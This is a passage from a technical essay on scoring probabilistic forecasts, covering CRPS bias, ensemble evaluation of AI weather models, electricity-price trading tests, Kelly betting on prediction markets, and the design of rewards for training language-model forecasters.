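When CRPS is estimated from ten draws, random variation in the draws alone gives the score of a single correct bell-curve forecast a standard deviation of about 37% of its average value. Averaging over 2,400 independent forecasts reduces this noise to less than 1%. That is too small to explain GPT-4o's lead, but large enough to make the order of Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Sundial uncertain, since their scores are within 1% of each other.

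A small sample can also bias the score. If an evaluator treats the ten values as the complete distribution, the average distance between two draws includes the zero distance of each value from itself. This makes the deduction for spread 10% too small and a correct forecaster's score 10% too high. Liu and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over pairs of different runs.

No formula can recover the tails from ten values. Even if the runs come from the true distribution, the outcome will fall outside their whole range 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time, so ten runs aren't enough for a 90% interval. The runs can still be used for a simple check of the spread. If outcomes fall outside the range much more often than 18% of the time, the runs are too close together.

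### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest remedy is to request the same kind of forecast from every entrant. Language models can state quantiles when prompted, as Chen, Liang and colleagues showed with their daily news questions. If they were prompted for the nine GIFT-Eval levels, their forecasts could be compared directly with those of the time-series models, and the temperature would matter much less.

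If some entrants can give only point forecasts, the evaluator can compare everyone's medians by absolute error and use the CRPS only for those that supplied distributions. The point forecasts have to be medians, however. Meyer and colleagues reran a public test of electricity demand in Australia that scored models by absolute error, even though three of the models, including TimesFM-2.5, reported means.

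An evaluator who wants a single CRPS table can attach past errors to the point forecasts, as Walz and colleagues did for weather forecasts. In TimesX, the evaluator would run each method on earlier stretches of the same series and record its errors. The evaluator should do the same for the time-series models' medians. A model's own quantiles add something only if they score better than its median with past errors attached, which a comparison with the median alone can't show.

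## Weather models: from one forecast to an ensemble

A weather model forecasts temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at up to several million points around the globe, and the values must be consistent with one another. Walz and colleagues attached past errors to each point's forecast, which gives a distribution for every place but doesn't produce a weather map. The first successful AI weather models produced one map per forecast, but these blurred at long range because of the error measure used in training. Newer models generate an ensemble, a set of possible futures, and researchers have had to change how they score the forecasts.

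### How squared error blurs a storm

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known model of the earlier kind. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on 39 years of past weather. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, then repeats this step using its own predictions as input until the forecast reaches ten days. Training minimized squared error, eventually over forecasts of up to three days.

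Predicting the mean minimizes expected squared error, but the mean of several weather maps may show weather that could never occur. Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit either a northern town or a southern one, with equal probability. The table shows the total squared error across both towns.

| Forecast | Storm hits north | Storm hits south | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 10 in the north, 0 in the south | 0 | 200 | 100 |
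| No storm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Strength 5 in both towns | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and forecasts are scored by squared error summed over both. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong town gets an error of 100 for the false alarm and another 100 for the missed storm, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Picking one town therefore gives an expected error of 100. Predicting strength 5 in both towns halves that to 50, even though this weather won't happen.

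The advantage of blurring a forecast grows with uncertainty. If a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to hit any of ten towns, placing it in one of them has an expected total squared error of 180, predicting no storm has 100, and predicting strength 1 everywhere has 90. A storm's position is much less certain ten days ahead than one day ahead, so a model trained to minimize squared error predicts smoother maps for later days. Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast on longer sequences improved its long-range scores and made its long-range forecasts blurrier.

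Averaging also distorts quantities calculated from the forecast. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, the mean wind is zero, even though the wind speed is certain to be 10 m/s. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that wind speeds calculated from GraphCast's forecasts were much too low on average.

### A single forecast against an ensemble mean

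Weather forecasters have run ensembles of physics-based models for about three decades. In a good ensemble for the two towns, half the members have a storm in the north and half have one in the south. Each member is a realistic map, but their average is a storm of strength 5 in both towns, the same blurred forecast that scores best under squared error.

Comparing a single forecast with an ensemble mean by squared error is therefore misleading. Let the outcome Y have variance σ², and suppose the ensemble is perfect, so that each member X is an independent draw from the same distribution as Y. Then

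E[(X − Y)²] = 2σ²

because the member and the outcome both vary. Averaging M members removes most of the members' variation:

E[(mean of M members − Y)²] = σ²(1 + 1/M)

If the standard deviation is 2 °C, a single member has a root mean squared error of 2.83 °C and the mean of 50 members has an error of 2.02 °C. The single forecast looks 40% worse, although both come from the same model with the same physics.

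Blurring affects how to read GraphCast's main result, because Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, which doesn't blur. They measured root mean squared error in 2018 on 1,380 targets, each a combination of weather variable, height and time ahead, and GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of them. To check how much of this came from blurring, they applied a blurring filter to each model's forecasts, fitted to minimize that model's error. GraphCast still had the smaller error on 88.0% of the targets. Blurring therefore explains few of the cases where GraphCast was more accurate, though it may explain more of the difference in accuracy. The check doesn't show that GraphCast would be more accurate than ECMWF's ensemble mean, because the ensemble mean averages many different forecasts and a filter can only smooth one.

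### How GenCast generates different futures

The obvious way to get an ensemble from a model like GraphCast is to run it many times from slightly different starting conditions. Price and colleagues tried this in their 2023 paper. The ensemble had a better CRPS than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on only 27% of targets. Its spread was consistently too small, as one would expect when every member is already a blurred average.

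GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, introduces randomness at every 12-hour step of a forecast. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a diffusion model, the type behind many AI image generators. At each step, GenCast starts with random noise and refines it in 20 passes, guided by the two most recent weather maps, into a predicted change that it adds to the latest map. It repeats this 30 times, with new noise each time, to produce one 15-day forecast in about eight minutes, and each run produces a different forecast because the noise is different.

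The training still uses squared error. The network learns to remove noise that Price and colleagues have added to real weather data, and the answer that minimizes its error is the average of all the clean maps that fit the noisy one. At the start of a forecast, the noise hides almost everything, so this average is blurred. As the noise decreases, the partly refined map fits one storm position better than the others, and the average of the maps that still fit becomes sharp. In the two-town example, each forecast would end up with the storm in one town.

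Price and colleagues compared 50 GenCast members with 50 ENS members for 2019. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Its largest gains were 10% to 30%, often in the first three to five days.

The percentage of targets won is a less precise measure of superiority than it looks, because a tiny but statistically significant win counts as much as a 30% win. The 1,320 targets also aren't independent tasks, as Price and colleagues point out. They overlap heavily, since a model that is good at predicting temperature five days ahead will probably be good at predicting it five and a half days ahead.

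### Training on the CRPS, and making it fair

ECMWF trained a model directly on the CRPS. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) start two or four copies of the model from the same weather, give each copy different random noise, and compute the CRPS of the resulting small ensemble at each point. When the outcome is uncertain, members that differ from each other score better than identical blurred ones.

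With so few members, the usual formula for the CRPS is badly biased. If the members are x₁ to x_M and the outcome is y, the ordinary and fair versions are

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − [1/(2M²)] Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|

where the last sum runs over all pairs j and k. The ordinary version has the bias that Liu and colleagues removed from their ten-run scores: a perfect ensemble of M members has an expected score 1 + 1/M times that of the full distribution. This is 2% too high for 50 members but 50% too high for two. The fair version divides by the number of pairs of different members and removes the bias.

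The bias matters more in training than in evaluation, because a model can lower a biased score by reducing its spread. Take a bell curve with true standard deviation s and a model that draws M members from a bell curve with the right center and standard deviation σ. The expected ordinary score is

√(2/π) × √(s² + σ²) − [(M − 1)/M] × σ/√π

For two members, this is lowest when σ = s/√7, or 38% of the correct spread s. For four members, the best σ is 63% of s. The fair version removes the factor (M − 1)/M, so the best σ is exactly s.

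The fair score can be perfect even when one member is badly wrong. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 °C, and two members had predicted 20 °C and 35 °C. The average error is 7.5, half the distance between the members is also 7.5, and the fair CRPS is zero, a perfect score. It would still be zero if the second member had predicted 100 °C. Exact matches like the first member's should be rare, but Lang and colleagues note that they are more likely in AI training, which often uses numbers with few digits. They therefore use an "almost fair" CRPS, a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary, which equals 0.19 in this example. For a bell curve, the spread that scores best under this mixture is about 5% too small with two members and 2% too small with four, which seems a small bias to accept for ruling out absurd members.

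Lang and colleagues tested 50 members of the AI model's ensemble against ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. The AI model's scores were 5% to 20% better for most variables above the surface, but worse in the stratosphere. According to ECMWF (2025), the operational version, AIFS ENS, has run alongside the physics-based system since 1 July 2025 and produces 51 forecasts at a time. ECMWF upgraded it to version 2 on 12 May 2026.

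### FGN and the systems of 2026

Google also switched to training on the CRPS. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN (functional generative network), the model that underlies Google's WeatherNext 2 system. At each six-hour step, FGN draws 32 random numbers, which alter the calculations throughout the network. It needs one pass through the network per step, while GenCast needs 39, and produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute.

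Random numbers can represent the unpredictability of the weather, but the model may also be wrong. Alet and colleagues therefore trained four networks and took 14 ensemble members from each, for a total of 56. They used the fair CRPS with two members for training but the ordinary CRPS for the final comparison. The fair correction assumes that members are independent draws, which the 56 members aren't, because exactly 14 come from each network.

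WeatherNext 3, described by Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, is a larger version that also takes in satellite images and issues a new 64-member forecast every hour. The main CRPS comparisons are:

| System | Opponent | Test period | Improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | ENS | 2019 | significant on 97.2% of targets |
| AIFS-CRPS | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | February to September 2024 | 5% to 20% for most variables above the surface |
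| FGN | GenCast | 2023 | 6.5% on average, with wins on 99.9% of targets |
| WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 | 2024 | about 5% above the surface |
| WeatherNext 3 | AIFS ENS version 2 | 1 July to 11 August 2026 | about 10% above the surface in the first week |

The last comparison is the most relevant to someone choosing a system today because it used the forecasts that both systems issued in real time. However, it lasted only six weeks and covered only one season. WeatherNext 3 had 13 more ensemble members, but under the ordinary CRPS this would account for only about 0.4% of the difference.

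Nobody measures the weather at every point on the globe, so evaluators usually compare forecasts with an analysis, a best estimate of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The choice of analysis can also favor one system. Rasp and colleagues scored the two systems against slightly different analyses and say that this explains part of WeatherNext 3's advantage at the surface. It still scored better on most surface variables after they allowed for the difference. Lang and colleagues found that a finer version of AIFS scored worse than a coarser one on wind and temperature about 1.5 km up when compared with an analysis, but much better when compared with weather balloon measurements.

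### Spread compared with error

The error of an ensemble's mean does not show whether its members are too similar. GenCast's ensemble mean was at least as accurate as ENS's on 96% of targets, but any ensemble with the same mean would have scored the same, including one with 50 identical members.

Evaluators therefore compare the spread with the error. In a perfect ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member, so the variance among the members averages σ² and the squared error of their mean averages σ²(1 + 1/M), as derived above. Once evaluators correct for the factor of 1 + 1/M, the typical spread should equal the typical error. A ratio of spread to error below 1 indicates overconfidence, and a ratio above 1 indicates underconfidence.

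GenCast's spread-to-error ratios were typically just below 1. AIFS-CRPS had too much spread outside the tropics for some variables, and Lang and colleagues suspect that its starting conditions were the cause. ECMWF adds extra differences to the starting conditions to make its physics-based ensemble reliable, but AIFS-CRPS has smaller errors and probably didn't need them.

Larger models tend to have the opposite problem, too little spread. A model learns how much spread to produce from its errors in training, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. Rasp and colleagues counteract this in WeatherNext 3 by switching off random parts of the network. During training, the same parts are switched off for all members of a small ensemble, so this adds no spread between them. In real forecasts, different parts are switched off for each member, which adds spread beyond what the model learned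 to produce.

WeatherNext 3's ensemble mean predicted the tracks and wind speeds of tropical cyclones slightly better than WeatherNext 2's did. But both models' ensembles had too little spread in wind speed and storm size relative to their errors, and WeatherNext 3's fell further short. A ranking by ensemble-mean error would show only the improvement. A coastal city deciding whether to evacuate also needs to know how much worse than the mean the storm could be.

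A ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient. The "climatological" forecaster in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, who reported the long-run spread every time, would have a ratio of 1 while knowing nothing about the particular case. A related check, the rank histogram, records where the outcome falls among the members sorted by size. With 50 reliable members, the outcome should fall into each of the 51 possible positions equally often. The climatological forecaster would pass this check too.

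### From members to event probabilities

An ensemble also gives probabilities of events. If 20 of 50 members predict more than 1 mm of rain in six hours, the forecast probability is 40%, and evaluators can apply the Brier score. Having a limited number of members worsens this score only slightly. If an event has true probability q, the share of M perfect members that predict it has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q)(1 + 1/M), which is 2% above the best possible score for 50 members.

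The log score would be much harsher. An event with a 1% chance appears in no member of a perfect 50-member ensemble about 60% of the time, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605. The raw ensemble then gives the event a probability of zero, and if the event happens, the log score is −∞. To use the log score, an evaluator would first have to smooth the probabilities.

GenCast had significantly better Brier scores than ENS for most forecasts of extreme heat, cold and wind. But Price and colleagues warn that the Brier score doesn't capture skill well when people need to act on a small probability, as with dangerous weather. For such decisions, the researchers also compare the cost of preparing with the loss from being unprepared.

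For rain, the measured improvement depends heavily on which observations are used to score the forecasts. In the first days of the forecast, WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS than WeatherNext 2 and ENS, by up to 60% when scored against satellite estimates, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. WeatherNext 3 was trained partly on the satellite estimates, so the 60% isn't an independent result. The gauge figure is for 24-hour totals and the other two are for six-hour totals, which may explain some of the gap.

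### What a place-by-place CRPS can't detect

The CRPS comparisons above score each place separately and then average the scores. For the two towns discussed earlier, a coherent ensemble might have a storm only in the north in half its members and only in the south in the other half. An incoherent ensemble might instead have a storm in each town independently in half its members, so that a quarter of the members have two storms and a quarter have none.

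| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a storm in each town | 50% | 50% |
| CRPS in each town | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that both towns are hit | 0% | 25% |
| CRPS for the average of the two towns | 0 | 0.625 |
| CRPS for the stronger of the two | 0 | 0.625 |

The two ensembles have the same CRPS, Brier score and spread in each town, so the incoherent one would serve a resident of either town just as well. But it would give a rescue service covering both towns a 25% chance of needing two crews, when the service is certain to need exactly one.

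The last two rows show the usual remedy, pooling. An evaluator takes the average or maximum over a region, both for each ensemble member and for the actual weather, and computes the CRPS from these values. Price and colleagues did this for regions from 120 to 3,828 km across. GenCast beat ENS on 98.1% of 5,400 targets for averages and 97.6% for maximums. Its CRPS was also about 20% better for the total output of groups of wind farms up to two days ahead. That total depends on whether the wind drops at all the farms at once.

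Pooling exposed a weakness in a simpler model that Price and colleagues built for comparison. It had GenCast's architecture but produced a single blurred forecast, which they turned into an ensemble by altering the starting conditions. The ensemble matched or beat ENS on 82% of targets for the place-by-place CRPS and 86% for regional averages, but only 50% for regional maximums, because blurring lowers the peaks that determine a maximum.

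FGN and AIFS train on a CRPS computed separately at each place, so the training score doesn't penalize incoherent maps. Alet and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a separate model for every location could achieve the best possible CRPS with no connection to its neighbors. They think FGN avoids this because its 32 random numbers each affect the whole globe. Each step has about 87 million output values but only 32 sources of variation, so the easiest way for the network to get the spread right everywhere may be to learn how places vary together. They acknowledge that this is speculation. A global source of randomness isn't essential, since AIFS uses separate noise for each location on its internal grid and its maps still keep a realistic amount of fine detail.

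The pooled scores support FGN's coherence. FGN beat GenCast by an average of 8.7% for regional averages and 7.5% for regional maximums, even though GenCast's training does cover the whole map together. But pooling tests only certain features, and some of FGN's humidity maps contain a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh and doesn't exist in the atmosphere. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which would force neighboring points to vary together more than they should.

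## Electricity prices and betting: forecasts judged by money

The value of a better electricity price forecast is easier to measure than the value of a better storm forecast to a coastal city. In Germany, an auction at noon sets a price for each hour of the next day, and every buyer pays that price. The owner of a large battery can buy in a cheap hour and sell in an expensive one, so an evaluator can rank forecasts by the profit they lead to and compare this with the ranking by CRPS.

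### Accuracy in three markets

Lipiecki and Weron tested nine pretrained models on day-ahead electricity prices in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025, without further training on these markets. Five are time-series models, among them Chronos-2, Moirai-2 and TimesFM-2.5. The other four, Mitra and three versions of TabPFN, take tables as input, with a row for each past day and columns for recent prices, expected demand, expected wind and solar output, and fuel prices. These four were trained only on artificial data, which can't have included the test prices.

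The two competing models were built for electricity prices. DDNN-JSU is a small neural network, retrained every day, that outputs a distribution for each hour. LEAR is a linear regression that gives a single price, and Lipiecki and Weron attached a year of past errors to that price. The errors and scores below are in euros per megawatt-hour (MWh), and lower is better.

| Model | Absolute error, Germany | Root mean squared error, Germany | CRPS, Germany | CRPS, Poland | CRPS, Spain |
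|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 22.59 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 12.81 | 22.74 | 9.33 | 9.64 | 8.35 |
| TabPFN-2 | 12.62 | 22.65 | 9.55 | 9.90 | 8.29 |
| DDNN-JSU | 14.58 | 24.96 | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 27.00 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| Mitra | 15.69 | 25.69 | 12.08 | 11.33 | 9.66 |
| LEAR | 15.93 | 26.67 | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 31.32 | 14.26 | 12.75 | 10.54 |
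| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 35.79 | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |

All three TabPFN models beat both LEAR and DDNN-JSU significantly on every measure in every market. TabPFN-3's CRPS was 12% to 15% lower than DDNN-JSU's. The error measures and the CRPS mostly agree, but in Poland LEAR had a slightly smaller absolute error than DDNN-JSU (14.86 against 14.97) and a smaller squared error, yet its CRPS was 4% worse. DDNN-JSU estimates a new spread for each hour of each day, which isn't possible with LEAR's fixed list of past errors.

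Moirai-2 comes last partly because it can't use the demand, weather and fuel data that the other models received. But more data doesn't always help. In *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026) trained an earlier Moirai further on German prices and got a CRPS of 14.2 for 2024. Adding data on demand, fuel or power generation worsened it to between 18.4 and 19.0. The same kinds of data improved the CRPS of a much smaller model designed for the task from 16.9 to 16.0. After training on 14 neighboring price zones, the small model matched ChronosX, an extended version of the original Chronos, at about 13.5. Lettner and colleagues ran each configuration only once and treat gaps below 0.5 as ties. The rankings of these models evidently depend a good deal on what data each one gets.

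### What the battery earned

Lipiecki and Weron then use each model's forecasts to run a 1 MWh battery, which loses about 10% of the energy in a full cycle and costs €25 per cycle to operate. The trader uses the median forecasts to choose one hour to buy and a later hour to sell, and submits both orders if the predicted profit is positive.

In the "unlimited" version, the orders have no price limit, so the trading rule uses only the median of the distribution. In the other versions, quantiles set the limits. At the 90% setting, the trader won't buy above the 95% quantile for the buying hour or sell below the 5% quantile for the selling hour. If either price is outside its limit, both orders lapse. At the 50% setting, the limits are the 75% and 25% quantiles, so more orders lapse. The versions with limits still use only three points of each distribution.

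| Best model by | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-2 |
| Squared error | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-2 |
| CRPS | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3 |
| Profit, unlimited | TabPFN-TS-3 | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-TS-3 |
| Profit, 90% limits | TabPFN-TS-3 | TabPFN-TS-3 | TabPFN-TS-3 |
| Profit, 80% and 70% limits | TabPFN-TS-3 | TabPFN-TS-3 | DDNN-JSU |
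| Profit, 60% and 50% limits | DDNN-JSU | DDNN-JSU | DDNN-JSU |

The most accurate model earned the most in only one of the 18 contests, unlimited trading in Poland. The differences were often tiny. In Germany, unlimited trading earned €132,716 over five years with TabPFN-TS-3 and €131,919 with TabPFN-3, a gap of 0.6% that could easily be luck.

Profit also distinguishes poorly between good and bad forecasts. TabPFN-3's CRPS in Germany was 44% lower than Moirai-2's, but its unlimited profit was only 8% higher. A trader with perfect foresight would have earned €143,474. To do well, a model only has to find a cheap hour and an expensive one, which are often obvious. If a forecast is €20 too high for every hour, its absolute error is large, but the cheapest and most expensive hours stay the same.

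### When the spread matters to a decision

Suppose a battery owner can buy electricity at €40, has running costs of €25, and expects to sell at an average of €75. Ignoring energy losses, the expected profit is €10. An owner who cares only about average profit should trade, however widely the selling price might vary.

Now suppose a single loss of more than €50 would bankrupt the owner, which would happen if the selling price fell below €15. If the price follows a bell curve with a mean of €75 and a standard deviation of €10, a price that low is six standard deviations below the mean and practically never occurs. With the same mean and a standard deviation of €40, it occurs 6.7% of the time, or about once in 15 trades. This owner should therefore trade only in the first case.

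The forecast also has to give the right central value. If the selling price is €60 with probability 90% and €210 with probability 10%, the mean is still €75 but the median is €60. A trader using a rule based on medians, like the one in the battery test, would expect a loss of €5 and skip a trade that earns €10 on average.

### A trading rule that rewards the wrong spread

Since the quantile limits depend on the spread, they might seem to test it. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, showed that a forecaster can earn more under such rules by overstating the uncertainty. In one of the cases they simulated, the buying price follows a bell curve around €50 and the selling price one around €100, each with a standard deviation of €10. If the two prices are independent and we ignore costs, the 50% setting gives these results:

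| Stated standard deviation | Chance that the trade goes through | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| €10 (correct) | 56% | €32.90 |
| €20 | 83% | €44.50 |
| no limits | 100% | €50.00 |

The wider forecast sets looser limits, and most of the extra trades it allows are profitable. The same seems to have happened with real prices, because every model in every market earned more without limits than at any limit setting. Tighter limits may have reduced TimesFM-2.5's profits. It gives quantiles only from 10% to 90%, and its profits at the 90% and 80% settings are identical, so the test apparently used its 10% and 90% quantiles for both. At the 90% setting in Germany, Moirai-2 earned 18% more than TimesFM-2.5 despite a worse CRPS.

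Limits prevent some large losses, which a cautious trader may value more than total profit. But they apply to each hour separately, although electricity prices in the two hours tend to rise and fall together. If both prices are €50 higher than expected, the profit hardly changes, but the buying limit still cancels the trade.

Hirsch and Ziel also tried a better rule, which simulates all 24 prices together and maximizes the average profit in the worst cases. This rule needs the joint distribution, but the best forecasts still didn't always earn the most. In their German test from the end of 2018 to 2023, a regression with resampled errors earned the most at the two more cautious settings, although its CRPS was worse, at 13.5 against 10.8 for the best models. At the most cautious setting, its returns should have fallen below a forecast threshold on 10% of days but did so on about 32%, so it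 made money by taking risks that its forecasts understated.

### Growth-optimal betting pays the log score

Under one betting rule, profit does match a proper score exactly. Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction f of her bankroll on a $1 prediction-market contract that trades at a price m, the market's probability of the event. She believes the true probability is p, which is higher than m. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't.

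Over many bets these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and long-run growth depends on the average logarithm. She therefore chooses f to maximize

p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the slope to zero gives the stake that John Kelly's 1956 work recommends, in the form found in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012):

f = (p − m)/(1 − m)

With this stake, the two factors simplify to p/m and (1 − p)/(1 − m). Her log growth is therefore

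ln p − ln m if the event happens, ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − m) if it does not

This is her log score minus the market's, on every bet and not just on average. If p is below m, she buys the opposite contract and the result is the same. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the equivalence as standard in forecasting.

For a price of 0.60 and a belief of 0.70, the stake is 0.10/0.40, a quarter of the bankroll. A bettor with $1,000 spends $250 on about 417 contracts. She ends up with $1,167 if she wins, a log growth of +0.154, or $750 if she loses, a log growth of −0.288. If her belief is right, the expected growth is 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288, or about 0.022 per bet.

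A bare "yes", taken as a probability of 100%, gives f = 0.40/0.40 = 1, so the bettor stakes everything and ends up with $1,667 or nothing. Someone who bets like this and is right 70% of the time has a 2.8% chance of still having any money after ten bets. Bankruptcy corresponds to the log score's infinite penalty for a forecast that is certain and wrong.

| True probability | Expected profit per contract | Log growth, 25% stake | Log growth, 12.5% stake | Log growth, 100% stake |
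|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 cents | 0.022 | 0.016 | −∞ |
| 65% | 5 cents | about 0 | 0.005 | −∞ |
| 60% | 0 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −∞ |

If the true probability is 65%, halfway between the bettor's estimate and the market price, she has an advantage on every contract, but her bankroll doesn't grow because she stakes too much. Halving her stake is the same as betting on an estimate of 65%. According to *KellyBench* (2026), the professional gambler Bill Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount because his estimates could be wrong.

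### Profit without a better forecast

Other staking rules pay for other things. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, found a matching bet for every strictly proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, the bettor buys 2(p − m) contracts. With y as the outcome (1 or 0), the profit before fees is

2(p − m)(y − m) = [(y − m)² − (y − p)²] + (p − m)²

The expression in square brackets is the bettor's improvement on the market's Brier score. The last term is the square of the bettor's disagreement with the market, so it is never negative. A bettor whose Brier score is better than the market's therefore always makes money, and a bettor whose score is somewhat worse can still make money.

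In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, an event has a 60% chance, the market price implies 50% and a forecaster gives 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33 and the market's is 0.25, so the market is more accurate. Yet the forecaster makes 10 cents on average from each contract, because its forecast and the true probability are both above the market's 50%. If it staked the Kelly fraction, 80% of its bankroll, on each bet, its expected log growth would be −0.29 per bet and it would soon lose nearly all its money.

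The same thing happens with real models. Gu and colleagues simulated bets on archived forecasts for Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts. One version of GPT-5.5 had a worse Brier score than the market but still returned 17% under the Brier bet. With full Kelly stakes, the published differences imply that four of the five models shown lost their entire stake, including two that were significantly more accurate than the market. Gu and colleagues attribute this to Kelly's sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. Ranking these models by profit would therefore give results that depend largely on the staking rule.

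### The gains reported in July 2026

In July, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the founder of one AI forecasting company said its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction, and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes both founders but notes that the stock market result could be luck.

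Luck might explain the $2 million. If prices equal the true probabilities, a bettor's expected wealth stays constant whatever the staking plan, so the chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35/2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. Fees make it smaller still. That would practically rule out luck for a single account chosen in advance, but Alexander heard about this account because it had won. If 57,000 people had each started with $35 and bet as boldly as possible, we would expect about one of them to reach $2 million.

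The growth rate itself is possible with skill. A 57,000-fold gain is a log growth of about 11, which would take some 500 bets like the one at 0.60, or two to three a day for seven months. The later bets are harder to believe, because a quarter of $2 million is $500,000 on a single contract, and an order of that size would usually push the price up well before the bettor had filled it. The early gains therefore say more about skill than the final dollar figure does, and a list of all the trades would say much more than either. (The figures may also be loose, since Alexander later describes the same gain as 100,000-fold.)

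The claimed stock market gain is easier to explain by luck. If such a portfolio has 12% yearly volatility, a 25% gain in one year is about two standard deviations. Among fifty funds with no skill, we would expect one to do that well.

Gu and colleagues published a smaller but better documented result. In April and May 2026, their agent traded on Kalshi for 26 days and turned $200 into $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so most of the profit came from a few of the 236 orders. Even the bettor who is right about the 70% needs about 350 independent bets before the average growth reaches twice its standard error.

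### Is profit a harder test than a score?

The best argument for judging forecasters by profit is that it measures what their forecasts add to the market price. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, point out that buying a contract at 99 cents proves almost nothing, whereas buying at 20 cents and being right shows that the model had information the crowd lacked. An average Brier score doesn't make this distinction, so a model that copies the market price can score very well even though its Kelly stake is zero and it earns nothing.

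Their own results show that profit depends on much besides accuracy. They gave each of six models $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, and over 57 days the models lost 22.6% on average. On Polymarket, where the same models traded for the last four weeks of that period, the average loss was 1.1%. The models had to choose from a fixed list of markets on Kalshi but could search for their own on Polymarket. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites this gap as evidence that profit depends on the choice of markets and the size and timing of bets as well as on accuracy. It proposes scoring each forecast directly against the market price. The difference between the forecast's log score and the market price's also does this, and it equals the growth of an ideal Kelly bettor's bankroll but requires no trading. It seems a better measure than profit for comparing forecasters.

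Real trades also show whether a forecaster could have acted on its advantage. On Kalshi, a buyer who accepts the current price pays a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026). At a price of 0.60, the fee is 1.7 cents, which cuts the expected growth in the example from 0.022 to 0.015. A forecaster who correctly puts the probability at 61% has a better expected score than the market but can't profit by buying, because the fee is larger than the 1-cent difference.

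Liquidity can matter even more. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated what election models would have earned by trading against Kalshi's prices in 2024. None would have made a profit on the presidential contests, where people traded more than $200 million. The only model that clearly beat Kalshi did so in House districts, where the contracts were six days old and accounted for less than a thousandth of the money in Kalshi's election markets.

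## Training a forecaster on a score

Developers can also use a score to train a forecaster. Google and ECMWF train weather models on the CRPS by calculating directly how each change to the network would affect the score. This is harder with a language model, which writes its reasoning and forecast piece by piece, so developers usually use reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. The model makes several attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored higher than the others.

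A forecaster can be trained on yes/no questions that have already resolved. For each question, the model sees only news from before a cutoff date and writes several separate answers, say eight, each ending in a probability. A program scores each probability against the outcome and subtracts the average of the eight scores. It then adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. This method doesn't require knowing the true probability of any event, because under a proper scoring rule the true probability earns the best score on average.

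### Paying only for the right answer

The usual reward for mathematics and coding is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a forecaster believes that "yes" has a 60% chance. If she answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, her expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p). This is the linear score, which rewards false certainty, so she does best by always saying "yes". The Brier and log rewards are highest at 60%:

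| Probability of "yes" | Right-answer reward | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.52 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 80% | 0.56 | −0.28 | −0.78 |
| 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | −∞ |

(The Brier reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.)

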